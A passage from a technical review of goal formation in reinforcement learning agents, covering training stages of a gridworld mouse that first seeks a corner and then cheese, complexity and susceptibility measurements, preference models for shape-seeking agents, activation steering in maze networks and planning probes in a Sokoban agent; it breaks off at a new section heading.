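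The table shows what an exact version of each policy does when the mouse starts in the centre of the grid. The last column gives the mean LLC that Elliott and colleagues estimated over 25 training runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Stage | Cheese in the corner | Cheese 3 up and 3 left | Cheese 3 down and 3 right | Mean LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up or left | 12.5 moves on average | Gets there 31% of the time | Never gets there | 28.4 (5.7) |
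| Corner | 10 moves | 6 moves | Never gets there | 126.2 (47.0) |
| Cheese | 10 moves | 6 moves | 6 moves | 328.7 (85.2) |

When the cheese is in a random cell, the corner policy reaches it in only 29% of possible arrangements. With α = 0.6, the mouse therefore misses the cheese in more than two out of five training episodes, yet it keeps this policy for a long time.

To label the stages, Elliott and colleagues treated each policy as a list of numbers, with four action probabilities for each arrangement. A checkpoint belonged to a stage if the distance between its list and one that fitted the stage's definition was at most 15% of the largest possible distance. Thresholds between 12% and 16% gave similar results. Above 16%, the corner stage appeared too early because the up-or-left policy fell within its threshold. In a few runs, they found that the mouse learned to go to the cheese in more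 than one step, with an extra stage in which it behaved optimally in only half of the arrangements, for example whenever it was not to the left of the cheese.

Each checkpoint's LLC estimate took about five hours of GPU time, using a sampler of the type that Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend. Sampling is harder here than in text prediction because an agent can do no worse than miss the cheese every time, whereas a language model's loss has no upper limit and can therefore distinguish even poor solutions. If the sampler drifts to generically bad policies, their regret provides little information about the solution it started from.

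### How the settings change the stages

Elliott and colleagues also trained agents with twelve combinations of α and γ, using 14 or 15 random seeds for each. The up-or-left stage began early in all of them. The number of updates that the mouse then needed to get to the corner stage closely followed the formula

−180 + 688α + 15.1/(1 − γ).

For α = 0.6, this gives about 990 updates when γ is 0.98 and about 740 when γ is 0.97. The effect of γ makes sense, because the closer γ is to 1, the less the mouse gains by hurrying. When the mouse starts in the centre with the cheese in the corner, changing from the up-or-left policy to the corner policy raises its expected reward by 0.039 if γ is 0.98, but only by 0.022 if γ is 0.99. The effect of α is more surprising, because Elliott and colleagues argue that a larger α increases the incentive to leave the up-or-left stage, yet in their fitted formula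 a larger α delays the change.

Some agents never go through the corner stage. With γ = 0.99 and α at 0.6 or 0.7, every run went directly from the up-or-left stage to the cheese stage, as did some runs with γ = 0.98 and α = 0.7. *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) also reports runs with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.99 that differed only in their random seed. A substantial share of these went through the corner stage, and a substantial share skipped it. So corner-seeking is not a necessary step towards cheese-seeking, and a developer could not rely on seeing it.

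At α = 1 the cheese is equally likely to be anywhere, and the agent learns to go to it without first favouring the corner. At α = 0 the cheese is always in the corner, so the corner policy has no regret and training does not push the agent away from it. If the cheese is moved in a test, such an agent still goes to the corner, which is the same problem as in CoinRun. Intermediate values of α can produce the same behaviour if training ends too soon. In Elliott and colleagues' main example, the agent was still seeking the corner after 2,000 updates, and they note that the designer could reasonably call an agent from that point "misaligned".

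### Whether corner-seeking is a goal

Elliott and colleagues write that an agent trained with α = 0 "will learn to desire only the top left corner". There is a good case for taking this fairly literally. The mouse reaches the corner from every starting cell by a shortest path. When the cheese is below and to the right of the mouse, every move takes the mouse further from the cheese, so the corner's location predicts its behaviour much better than the cheese's location does. The corner is also where the reward usually was, so we would expect a misgeneralising agent to pursue it. In the mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, where walls often block the direct route, agents with a similar network reliably reached the corner when the cheese was somewhere else. It would be odd if the mouse in the open grid had learned something completely different.

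But the mouse could also be following a reflex: move up or left, whichever the edge of the grid doesn't block. This rule leads to the corner from everywhere, and nothing in it refers to the corner. In fact, the mouse needs even less than that. In the up-or-left stage it ignores everything it sees, and it still ends up in the corner from every starting cell unless it happens to hit the cheese on the way, because the edges stop it. The corner policy can be obtained from the up-or-left policy by adding four prohibitions:

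- In the top row, do not move up.
- In the left column, do not move left.
- Directly below the cheese, do not move left.
- Directly to the right of the cheese, do not move up.

In their paper on susceptibilities, Elliott and colleagues describe the up-or-left policy as "blind" and say that the agent at the corner stage uses the positions of the mouse and cheese only in a simple way, to avoid moving too far up or left. On this view, the comparison with mazes is misleading because an agent in a maze needs more than a reflex to avoid getting stuck, while the mouse in the open grid does not.

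Researchers cannot tell the two descriptions apart by watching the mouse in the open grid. In an empty rectangle, the shortest paths to the top-left corner are exactly the sequences of up and left moves that never run into the edge, so "take a shortest path to the corner" and "move up or left unless blocked" allow the same actions in every arrangement. More data would not help, because researchers can already read the agent's action probabilities in all 14,520 arrangements.

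This limits what the first two tests of a goal can show. On the convergence test, the mouse reaches the same outcome from varied starting points, but so would a policy that ignores its input, and the mouse has no obstacles to get around. On the prediction test, the corner does well as an objective. When the cheese is out of reach and the mouse is away from the top and left edges, up and left are equally good ways to the corner, so the objective gives each a probability of 0.5, compared with 0.25 under random guessing. The MEG score in those positions is therefore log 2, or 0.69. But a rule that chooses randomly between up and left predicts the mouse's moves equally well. The behaviour rules out the cheese as the mouse's goal but doesn't establish that the corner is its goal.

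The cheese stage does better on both tests. The place where the mouse ends up now moves with the cheese, so the network can't rely on a fixed direction and has to take account of where the cheese is relative to the mouse. But "step to a neighbouring cell that is nearer the cheese" is also a simple rule, and in an open grid it too allows all the shortest paths and no others. The transition from the corner stage to the cheese stage clearly changes the outcome that the mouse brings about. The network might have replaced one goal with another, formed its first goal, or replaced one rule with a more complicated one.

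A single blocked cell would help to decide between these possibilities. The mouse would start in the left column with the block directly above it. An agent with the reflex can't move up or left, so it would stay where it is. An agent heading for the corner would step right, go up past the block and return to the left column. A block between the mouse and a piece of cheese in the same column would test the cheese stage in the same way. However, a mouse trained in the open grid has never seen an inner wall, so it might fail because it hasn't learned to get around one. Training with obstacles from the start would avoid this, but it might also change which stages appear. Elliott and colleagues suggest extending their experiment to mazes, but their purpose is to see whether the LLC can detect changes in how an agent performs outside its training situations.

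Moving the cheese in the middle of an episode would reveal little about this network. It has no memory, so it would respond as if the episode had started with the cheese in the new position, and that response is already known. In an agent with memory, the same test would show whether it was following the cheese or carrying out a route it had chosen at the start.

A better test might use a wrong target whose position varies between levels. In another environment from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the maze contains a dish as well as the cheese. The two are usually in the same place during training, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. Because the dish can be anywhere, a tendency to move "up or left" could not explain a stage in which an agent headed for the dish before it learned to head for the cheese. In that environment, standard training already produced the intended behaviour when about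 1% of levels separated the two targets, so such a stage might be brief or absent at higher proportions.

### What the complexity measurements added

The LLC rose quickly at both transitions, as the theory predicted, but it wasn't needed to find them. Elliott and colleagues identified the stages by comparing policies. Regret also fell at the same moments, so a change was visible in the regret curve.

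The LLC contains some information that the regret does not. If it were just the regret inverted, it would rise by the same amount per unit of reward gained at both transitions. Elliott and colleagues tested this on the 23 runs that went through all three stages and found that the two amounts clearly differed (p ≈ 0.0001). The LLC also isn't a measure of the size of the weights, which grew steadily throughout training rather than in steps.

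The LLC can also be estimated as if the cheese were always in the corner, whatever the value of α in training. The corner policy and the cheese policy both have zero regret in those episodes, yet the estimate often spiked or changed slope when the agent passed from one stage to the other. Such a signal would be useful for detecting goal misgeneralisation. But these estimates varied much more within stages and between runs than the ordinary ones, so someone who did not know when the transition happened might have trouble finding it.

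The measurements also make it possible to check how well the free energy formula explains the stages. For exact versions of the three policies, with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, the regret works out at 0.513 for up or left, 0.373 for the corner and 0 for the cheese. Together with the mean LLCs, the formula for the critical sample size gives the number of episodes after which a Bayesian learner would prefer the more complex policy in each pair:

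| Simpler policy | More complex policy | Episodes until the preference switches |
|---|---|---|
| Up or left | Corner | 6,100 |
| Up or left | Cheese | 5,000 |
| Corner | Cheese | 4,600 |

A Bayesian learner would therefore switch directly from the up-or-left policy to the cheese policy after about 5,000 episodes. It would skip the corner stage, which is the candidate for a proxy goal, because the cheese policy would already be ahead of both others by the time the corner policy overtook the up-or-left policy.

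The real agent was still in the corner stage after 2,000 updates, or at least 19 million episodes. The difference in timescale is not a serious problem for the theory, because the units of reward are arbitrary and a smaller weight on each episode would delay all three switches without changing their order. The order also doesn't depend only on these averages. In the 23 runs, the LLC rose more per unit of reward at the first transition than at the second, which is the condition for a Bayesian learner to skip the middle stage. The calculation still doesn't refute the theory, since the LLC estimates depend on the sampler's settings and the formula leaves out smaller terms. Nor does it refute the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which only requires a switch between each pair of successive solutions. But the formula does not seem to explain why the agent stays in the corner stage for so long during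 training.

A lack of exploration may be a better explanation. A mouse that almost always moves up or left practices those moves often, so it can quickly learn when to stop. It seldom moves down or right, so it rarely finds cheese that way and has little chance to learn that these moves can be rewarded. Forcing the mouse to make an occasional random move during training would test this. If the corner stage became much shorter, a lack of exploration had probably kept the mouse there.

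We also cannot tell from the LLC whether corner-seeking is a goal. The LLC rose from 126 to 329, and we would expect such an increase whether the mouse had acquired a new target or had learned a longer list of rules that covered more of the grid.

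## Inside the gridworld agent: what changes between stages

The mouse's moves in the open grid can't show whether it was aiming for the corner or following a rule that happened to lead there. In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott and colleagues looked inside the network as the mouse went through the up-or-left, corner and cheese stages, using a method that Baker and colleagues had developed for language models. They found internal changes that couldn't be seen from the mouse's behaviour, though it is less clear what these changes have to do with goals.

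### Measuring the response to a starting position

In a language model, a susceptibility measures how one part of the network responds to a small change in the mix of text. For the mouse agent, the researchers instead make one of the 14,520 arrangements of mouse and cheese slightly more likely as a starting position and calculate how the complexity of one part of the network changes.

Elliott and colleagues divide the network into six parts. Three convolutional blocks process the grid as an image, two feedforward layers combine the results, and a policy layer turns them into a probability for each move. Each starting position therefore has six susceptibilities, one for each part. The formula is the one for language models with regret in place of loss, χ = −Cov(φ, ΔG), where ΔG is the regret from the chosen position minus the average regret over all positions. They interpret a positive value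 to mean that more episodes from that position would make the part more complex, and a negative value to mean that more episodes would make it simpler. A small shift in the mix of episodes cannot change the LLC itself, which takes fixed fractional values such as 1/2 and 1/4, but it can change an approximation to the LLC at the limited resolution of the sampler.

### From the last layers to the convolutional blocks

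The researchers grouped the starting positions by where the mouse is relative to the cheese. In the easy positions, the mouse is directly to the right of the cheese, directly below it, or both below and to the right, so it can reach the cheese by moving only up and left. These are the 29% of positions that the corner policy already handles. The rest are the hard positions.

The table summarises ten runs with α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98. The second column gives the standard deviation of the susceptibilities across all positions and parts, averaged over the runs.

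| Point in training | Spread of susceptibilities | Parts with most of the complexity | Pattern among positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up or left | 0.0004 | Last two layers | Easy positions spread out, hard ones mostly near zero |
| Corner | 0.003 | Convolutional blocks | The same |
| Cheese, at the start | 0.012 | Convolutional blocks | Hard positions form a separate cluster |
| Cheese, at the end | 0.002 | Convolutional blocks | The clusters have begun to merge |

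In the up-or-left stage the mouse ignores what it sees, so changing the convolutional blocks makes little difference, and they account for only 1.2% of the variation in the susceptibilities. To follow the corner policy, the mouse has to notice when it is at an edge or in line with the cheese. As expected, the complexity of the convolutional blocks rises sharply when the mouse shifts to this policy, which suggests that the refined LLC can identify which part of an agent is changing. But the rise only shows when the network began to use its input, which it would need to do to follow a simple rule as well as to pursue a goal.

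Elliott and colleagues make the stronger claim that the network already has some latent "understanding" of the environment's geometry in the up-or-left stage. Their evidence is that the susceptibilities separate the easy positions from the hard ones before the policy does. A simpler explanation is that small changes to the network's weights usually leave the regret unchanged from positions where the mouse cannot reach the cheese, but make success more or less likely from positions where it sometimes does. A network with no access to the grid, which could only adjust how often it moves up and how often left, would therefore show much the same separation.

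### Removing a few starting positions

In the up-or-left stage, two small groups of hard positions had susceptibilities about four times as large as those of comparable hard positions. In one group, the cheese is just to the right of the top-left corner and the mouse starts on the left edge. In the other, the cheese is just below the corner and the mouse starts on the top edge. Elliott and colleagues suspected that these positions help the network reach the cheese stage later, so they trained new agents without them.

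| Training positions | Runs | In the cheese stage by step 5,000 | In the cheese stage by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 105 | 35.2% | 91.4% |
| Without the positions near the top-left corner | 100 | 18.0% | 67.0% |
| Without their mirror images near the bottom-right corner | 100 | 37.0% | 89.0% |

The effect is large for such a small change. The two groups contain about 20 positions, based on a count of grid cells, and at α = 0.6 these account for fewer than one training episode in a thousand. Removing a similar set of positions at the opposite corner, as a control, made no significant difference, so the effect does not come from just having fewer positions to train on.

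Elliott and colleagues suggest that these positions matter so much because the network handles whole groups of positions together, which would make these few the main way for the hard positions to influence its weights early on. The grid's layout suggests a more concrete reason. A mouse that starts on the left edge and moves only up or left ends up in the corner, right next to the cheese. If it has a 1% chance of stepping right on each move, it will find the cheese within 50 moves about 40% of the time. From most hard positions, one stray move would achieve nothing. The 20 positions may therefore give the mouse its easiest chance to learn that moving right or down can lead to the cheese.

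This supports the idea that the corner stage lasts so long because the mouse explores too little. It is also a practical success for the method, because even while the policy was still ignoring its input, the susceptibilities identified positions that affected later training. The positions help but are not necessary, since two thirds of the runs reached the cheese stage without them.

### Two clusters at the start of the cheese stage

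When the mouse begins to go to the cheese from everywhere, its behaviour no longer shows which positions are easy and which are hard, but the susceptibilities still do. Those for the hard positions move away from zero and cluster at large positive values, while those for the easy ones stay close to zero or below it.

Elliott and colleagues interpret this as a mixture of algorithms. A program might send some inputs to a simple subroutine and others to a more complex one, and a network could do roughly the same. They propose that the network keeps a simple subroutine from the corner stage for the easy positions and builds a new one for the rest. If so, the change from corner to cheese was more like adding rules for new cases than giving a general navigation procedure a new target.

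A cluster is not by itself evidence of an earlier stage, because clusters also appear under uniform training (α = 1), which has no corner stage. In 79% of the researchers' 101 such runs, one or two of the four straight directions (the mouse directly right of, left of, above or below the cheese) stood out in the susceptibilities. The direction varied between runs and depended mainly on the random initial weights. When the researchers retrained from the same initial weights with different random episodes, the same direction stood out each time.

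The mix of training positions also affects the clusters. When Elliott and colleagues started an extra 20% of episodes with the mouse directly to the right of the cheese, that direction alone stood out in 60 of 100 runs, compared with around 15% under uniform training. With an extra 30%, it stood out in 77. In the runs with α = 0.6, every episode with the cheese in the corner starts from an easy position, so easy positions make up 57.5% of training episodes, about twice their share of all positions. They could form a cluster because the network was trained on them more, whether or not it went through a corner stage. The cluster also does not appear consistently when the researchers measure the same networks with uniformly distributed starting positions.

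The two clusters might reflect only which skills survive the sampler's large random changes to the weights, without there being two subroutines. In one representative run, the estimated LLC at the start of the cheese stage was 475 and the factor nβ was 1,000. By the formula for the estimate, the sampled networks' average regret was about 0.475 higher than the checkpoint's. The corner policy's regret is only 0.373, so the typical sampled network did worse than one that heads for the corner. If most sampled networks fail from the hard positions, their regret from those positions will hardly vary, and the formula for χ will tend to give those positions positive susceptibilities.

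A related measurement is consistent with this. Elliott and colleagues calculated the sampled networks' average regret separately for each straight direction. Early in the cheese stage, directions with higher regret also had higher susceptibilities, with a mean rank correlation of 0.87 over 30 runs with α = 0.6. They take this as further evidence that the network has a real asymmetry, and it probably does. But the network could be using the same algorithm in every direction and be more robust in some than in others.

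### The steering test

A test that does not use the sampler would help, and Elliott and colleagues ran one by changing the network's activations, the internal values it computes for a given input. They reasoned that a more specialised algorithm should be harder to disrupt. For each layer, they did the following:

1. Place the mouse directly in line with the cheese and record the layer's activations.
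2. Move the cheese to the mirror-image position on the other side of the mouse and record them again.
3. Add s times the difference to the original activations, and find the smallest s at which the network stops favouring the move towards the cheese.

With s = 1, the layer's activations are exactly those for the mirrored cheese. A threshold of 0.5 means the network's output switches when the activations are halfway to those values.

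The main test used agents trained with α = 1. Of 101 runs, 79 had one or two directions that stood out in the susceptibilities and gave valid measurements for all four. The table shows how much higher the threshold was for those directions than for the others.

| Layer changed | Mean difference in threshold | Runs with a positive difference |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional block 1 | −0.025 | 37% |
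| Convolutional block 2 | +0.009 | 54% |
| Convolutional block 3 | +0.073 | 68% |
| Feedforward layer 1 | +0.080 | 72% |
| Feedforward layer 2 | +0.076 | 76% |

From the third block onwards, the directions that stood out resisted steering more, and this is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻⁷ in each of those layers). The differences are modest, at less than a tenth of the distance between the two sets of activations. Still, two quite different methods indicate that the network treats some directions differently, although it behaves equally well from all of them. These agents never had a corner stage, so the result gives no evidence about what such a stage leaves behind.

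In runs with α = 0.5, the agreement was partial. The mouse was harder to steer when it was to the right of the cheese or below it, the two straight directions among the easy positions. This was true in nearly all the runs, including those where these directions did not stand out in the susceptibilities. In a statistical model of 64 runs, knowing which two directions were easy explained 42% of the variation in steering thresholds at the end of training. Adding susceptibilities measured under uniform starting positions raised this to 44%.

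### The clusters merge while behaviour stays fixed

During the cheese stage the policy hardly changes, but the network continues to simplify. In 29 of 30 runs with α = 0.6, the LLC fell between the start and the end of the stage, and in the median run it ended at 36% of its initial value. In the ten runs that the researchers followed most closely, the distance between the two clusters shrank along with the LLC. Elliott and colleagues noted the fall in the LLC in their earlier paper and suggested that training was finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. The merging clusters suggest that the network may be simplifying by ceasing to treat easy and hard positions separately.

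Part of the merging happens only because all the susceptibilities get smaller. The distance between the clusters, divided by the spread within them, still fell during training, but much less consistently than the distance alone.

The steering results are harder to reconcile with this account. In the agents trained with α = 1, a direction stood out in the susceptibilities in 80 of 101 runs early in the cheese stage, but in only 2 of 97 at the end. Yet the directions that had stood out early were still harder to steer at the end, by 0.127 on average, compared with 0.076 early on. If the network had come to treat all directions alike, this difference should have disappeared. Elliott and colleagues conclude that the asymmetry has more than one component and that susceptibilities detect only some of them. They cannot tell whether the network's subroutines become equally complex, whether the network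 reorganises itself without becoming simpler, or whether all the differences shrink together until they are too small to detect.

For anyone hoping to monitor an agent, this means that a structure can fade from one measurement while another still detects it.

### Whether corner-seeking survives

When an agent moves from a wrong target to the right one, a developer would want to know whether the old tendency is gone or only hidden. Elliott and colleagues investigated this by comparing runs with the same settings but different histories. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, 79 of 104 runs went through the corner stage and 25 skipped it. If the corner policy leaves a trace, the easy positions should stand out more in the 79 runs that went through that stage.

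The researchers took the average susceptibility of positions where the mouse is below and to the right of the cheese, and subtracted the average for the other three diagonal directions. The two groups differed clearly at the end of training (p ≈ 0.0002), and the longer a run had spent in the corner stage, the more these positions stood out.

However, runs that spend longer in the corner stage tend to reach the cheese stage later, which leaves less time for the clusters to merge before training stops. When Elliott and colleagues compared each run 6,000 steps after it entered the cheese stage, the difference between the groups was no longer significant (p = 0.15), though a weak correlation with time spent in the corner stage remained (−0.22, p = 0.03). The smaller group had only 25 runs, so the comparison could have missed a small remaining difference.

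The steering test gave the opposite of what a residue predicts. If the network had kept its corner subroutine, the two easy straight directions should have been especially hard to steer in the runs that went through the corner stage. They were harder to steer in the runs that skipped it:

| When measured | Extra resistance, corner stage skipped | Extra resistance, corner stage visited |
|---|---|---|
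| Start of the cheese stage | 0.193 | 0.111 |
| End of training | 0.297 | 0.176 |

Elliott and colleagues leave this unexplained. They suggest that the network may really have inherited a subroutine but erased it quickly, or that the clusters may be a temporary effect of a recent transition. They cannot tell from their data which is right. The evidence for a lasting residue is weak, and over-represented training positions could explain why easy positions stand out in both groups.

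None of these measurements directly tests whether the finished agent still tends to go to the corner. A network can have both tendencies at once. For example, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* examines one agent in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the old corner. Three distances, such as the one from the corner to the cheese, predicted its choice 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. The mouse in the open grid shows no such split once it reaches the cheese stage, so if it still has a preference for the corner, the cheese must override it.

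One way to look for such a preference would be to remove the cheese from the grid and see where the mouse goes. But even a network with no preference left over from the corner stage might head for the corner, because the cheese was usually there. The test would therefore need to compare runs that went through the corner stage with runs that skipped it.

### Limits of the method

Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that the method shares the limits of the underlying theory, including that Bayesian learning differs from actual training and that the theory excludes most environments with random outcomes. They have also tested the method on only one small environment, where they can calculate regret exactly and try every starting position.

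The researchers varied the starting positions but not the rewards, and varying the rewards could reveal different aspects of the network. They also did not systematically check how the clusters depend on the sampler's settings, which is a significant gap because the samples seem to move far from the checkpoint. When the researchers tried to use susceptibilities to choose training positions that would change how the clusters develop, they did not get clear results.

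Compute is another obstacle. The sampling took around 9,000 GPU hours, three times as many as training all the agents. Researchers have applied the LLC and related methods to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, according to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), but those calculations only need the model to process text. Estimating an agent's regret normally requires playing out whole episodes for every sample.

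### Whether the network represents its target

The steering experiment makes the network stop favouring the move towards the cheese by changing all the activations in a layer at once. With s = 1, the later layers receive exactly what they would receive if the cheese were on the other side, so the result is the same as moving the cheese. Any network that uses the cheese's position would respond, even one that had merely memorised the right move for each arrangement, so the experiment is not an editing test for a representation of the target.

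*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* came much closer to isolating a representation by identifying 11 channels that track the cheese. Replacing their values with values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the agent's most likely move at the decision point in 40% of mazes. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the move changed in only 11%. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value was often enough to send the agent towards a chosen part of the maze.

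Elliott and colleagues found nothing comparable in the open grid, but their method was not designed to find such things. Susceptibilities relate large parts of the network to starting positions. They show structure organised by where the mouse is relative to the cheese, but we would expect this whether the network steers towards a target or applies a list of rules. No one has identified a representation of the corner in the corner stage either.

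The network has the same general design as the one in the maze study, so the same search could be done. At checkpoints before and after the transition to the cheese stage, researchers could look for channels that track the cheese, edit them, and see when the edits begin to redirect the mouse. In the corner stage, they could look for values that mark the top-left cell and try to move the mark to another cell. If the mouse then went to the new cell, that would be much better evidence of a goal than anything in the susceptibilities.

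## Goal formation in agents followed with other methods

The LLC can show when an agent changes, but not what it pursues. To study what it pursues, other researchers offer the agent a choice of targets, edit its internal values, or read out its plans. In some cases they repeat the measurement during training.

### Agents that choose between coloured shapes

The gridworld mouse first headed for a fixed corner, which it could have reached by following a simple rule. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) instead place the agent and a goal object in random cells of an 8-by-8 maze, with new random walls each episode. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. There are twelve possible goal objects, which combine three colours (black, red and blue) with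 four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). The object might be a red cross in every episode, for example.

Some agents trained on one goal object for 3 million steps, and others did the same and then trained on a second goal object for another 3 million. Brown and Young call these periods stages, but they fixed the periods in advance, so "task" is a better word. They trained 108 agents this way, and another 190 in a maze that also contained an object that gave no reward.

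They then put each agent in new mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, if either. They tried 276 pairs of objects, including some with a new colour or shape, and ran 100 episodes for each pair.

Nothing in training forced these choices to be consistent. An agent could have preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score V and assumed that

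P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(V_B − V_A)).

They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. With near ties excluded, the scores correctly predicted the more popular object 89.7% of the time. So most of an agent's choices fit a single ranking.

Averaging the scores over all objects with a given colour or shape showed which features the agents favoured. Shape usually mattered more than colour. The cross had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. But an agent trained on red diamonds mostly pursued red objects, while one trained on red crosses mostly pursued crosses. Colour and shape had coincided during both agents' training, so the reward did not determine which of them each agent would pursue.

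Preferences from the first task often persisted after training on the second. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds. If the two goal objects shared a feature, the agent came to favour that feature more and learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses never valued crosses nearly as much as an agent trained only on red crosses.

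### A model of how the preferences form

Brown and Young explain these results with a model that they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, which determine how much the agent values each colour and shape. The value of an object is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. During a task, the model raises the value of the goal object by small steps until it reaches a fixed level, 1/τ. Other objects gain or lose value according to how similar they are to the goal object. If training runs to convergence with no other object in the maze, the result for any object x is

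new value of x = old value of x + (1/τ − old value of g) × K(x, g) / K(g, g),

where g is the goal object and K measures similarity. The similarities are not Brown and Young's own judgments. They are fitted to the agents' choices, and the same 57 fitted numbers serve for all 298 agents.

The table applies this formula with the fitted similarities and the fitted level of 1.43, starting from values of zero for simplicity.

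| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

After training on red diamonds, a red cross is already worth 0.60, because the value of red outweighs the slightly negative value of the cross. The second task therefore has to add only 0.83 instead of 1.43, and some of that goes to red. The cross ends up with much less value than it would have without the training on red diamonds. A similar effect occurs in animal learning, where a signal that already predicts food can prevent an animal from learning about a new signal.

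By this calculation, the agent in the third row would still choose a red diamond over a red cross 56% of the time, even though its latest training rewarded it only for reaching red crosses. The second task never included a diamond, so it did not discourage the agent from going to one. The 56% is a prediction from a simplified version of the model, not a measurement, but it fits the persistence that Brown and Young observed.

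To measure how well the model predicts, they compared its probabilities with the observed frequencies using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match.

| Prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| All outcomes equally likely | 0.368 |
| Model that uses only the last task | 0.204 |
| Model that uses both tasks but ignores their order | 0.153 |
| Full model | 0.151 |
| Scores fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.092 |

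The model did almost as well on training histories it had not been fitted to, with an error of 0.153. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one task, it still predicted the agents with two tasks fairly well, with an error of 0.185. The first task matters, but its position in the sequence matters much less on average, though it makes a large difference in some cases, such as those in the last two rows of the earlier table.

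These results do not show whether preferences shift abruptly or gradually, because Brown and Young measured them only at the end of each task. Their model changes the values gradually, but they fitted it to these end points, which a sudden switch halfway through a task could also produce. The only measurements over time are reward curves. Reward often dropped when the goal object changed and then recovered quickly, except in some cases where the agent already went for a feature of the new object. A quick recovery shows that the agent soon learned to reach the new object, but not when, or whether, it came to prefer that object to the old one.

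The study also used only one type of network and one random seed for each training history. Its evidence is entirely behavioural, so it does not show whether an agent represents its target or compares the two objects. A network that moves towards whatever produces the strongest response in its visual layers could also make consistent choices.

### Editing a target inside a maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* is the best-known attempt to find a target inside an agent. It studied a network from the maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, trained with the cheese always in a 5-by-5 region at the top right. The researchers could partly redirect the agent by editing 11 channels that track the cheese, in a layer about halfway through the network.

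They also tried a cruder edit that did not depend on these channels. They recorded the layer's activations in a maze with the cheese and in the same maze without it, and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, often acting as if it could not see it, but adding the vector had no effect. They made a similar vector for the top-right corner. Adding it sent the agent to the corner more often, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector at the same time produced both effects.

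The edits therefore influenced two targets separately, which supports the claim that the network had more than one. But the agent sometimes ignored an edited location, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese, and it was harder to steer to locations far from the route to the corner.

The agent's choices also provide some evidence about whether it compares its options. If it were weighing up two routes, we would expect its choice to depend on the number of steps to the cheese. Straight-line distance helped to predict its choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. They conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the agent's pursuit of it, which sounds more like a response to a stimulus than a comparison of outcomes.

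The researchers examined a finished network, so they could not say when the channels began to track the cheese or when the agent began to rely on them. Brown and Young, who cite this work, studied the effect of training history but did not look inside their agents. Research on planning has combined the two approaches by editing an agent's internal plans and taking measurements at training checkpoints.

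### When planning appears in Sokoban

A model-free agent has no built-in simulator for trying out actions before taking them. Taufeeque and colleagues studied a model-free agent that plays Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a similar agent and measured when those plans appeared during training.

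Probes were trained to predict two things about each square of the board from the network's internal values at that square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions map the agent's intended routes. Probes given only the board did much worse, so the network's internal values contained information that was not obvious from the board.

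The maps became more accurate when Bush and colleagues made the agent wait before its first move, which gave it more time to compute. In one set of levels, the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the agent needs to enter later. The agent could solve at least half of these levels without waiting when the corridor was 2 squares long, but it had to wait three steps to do so when the corridor was 14 squares long. We would expect this from a search that works its way along the corridor. In other examples, the agent changed its plan when the researchers added a wall across its route mid-episode, but it sometimes missed the new shortcut when they removed a wall.

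To test whether the agent's plans affected its behaviour, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one, then added the probes' direction vectors to the network's internal values so that the plan followed the long route. The agent then walked the long way in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% when random vectors of similar size were added instead. Making it push a box the long way was harder, with success rates of 56% to 81%.

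This is strong evidence that the agent uses its plans, but it does not quite meet the editing test for a goal. The edits changed the route, but the boxes still ended up on the targets. To pass the test, an edit would have to make the agent treat an ordinary square as a target and push a box there.

The Sokoban agent comes closest to passing the comparison test. It seems to draft a route, find that it does not work, and replace it. It also sometimes changes which target a box should go to. However, the evidence that it evaluates plans this way comes mainly from selected examples.

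Bush and colleagues tracked how planning developed in an agent trained for 250 million moves, taking a checkpoint every million moves for the first 50 million. They trained new probes at each checkpoint because the agent's behaviour kept changing, and so did the correct answers for the probes. The plans largely emerged near the start of training, though they were still somewhat less accurate after 50 million moves than at the end. Over those 50 million moves, the agent also became able to solve extra levels when it had time to wait, and this ability correlated closely with the accuracy of the plans.

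The correlation does not prove that the plans caused the improvement, because both could have come from the agent getting better in general. Bush and colleagues made their edits only in the finished agent. Repeating them at the checkpoints would show when the plans began to control behaviour. They describe the change as early but do not call it sudden. The change is also in how the agent pursues an outcome, which may develop at a different time from which outcome it pursues. An agent could head for targets before it learns to plan, or keep using the same planning procedure after its target changes.

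### A sudden change in a foraging agent

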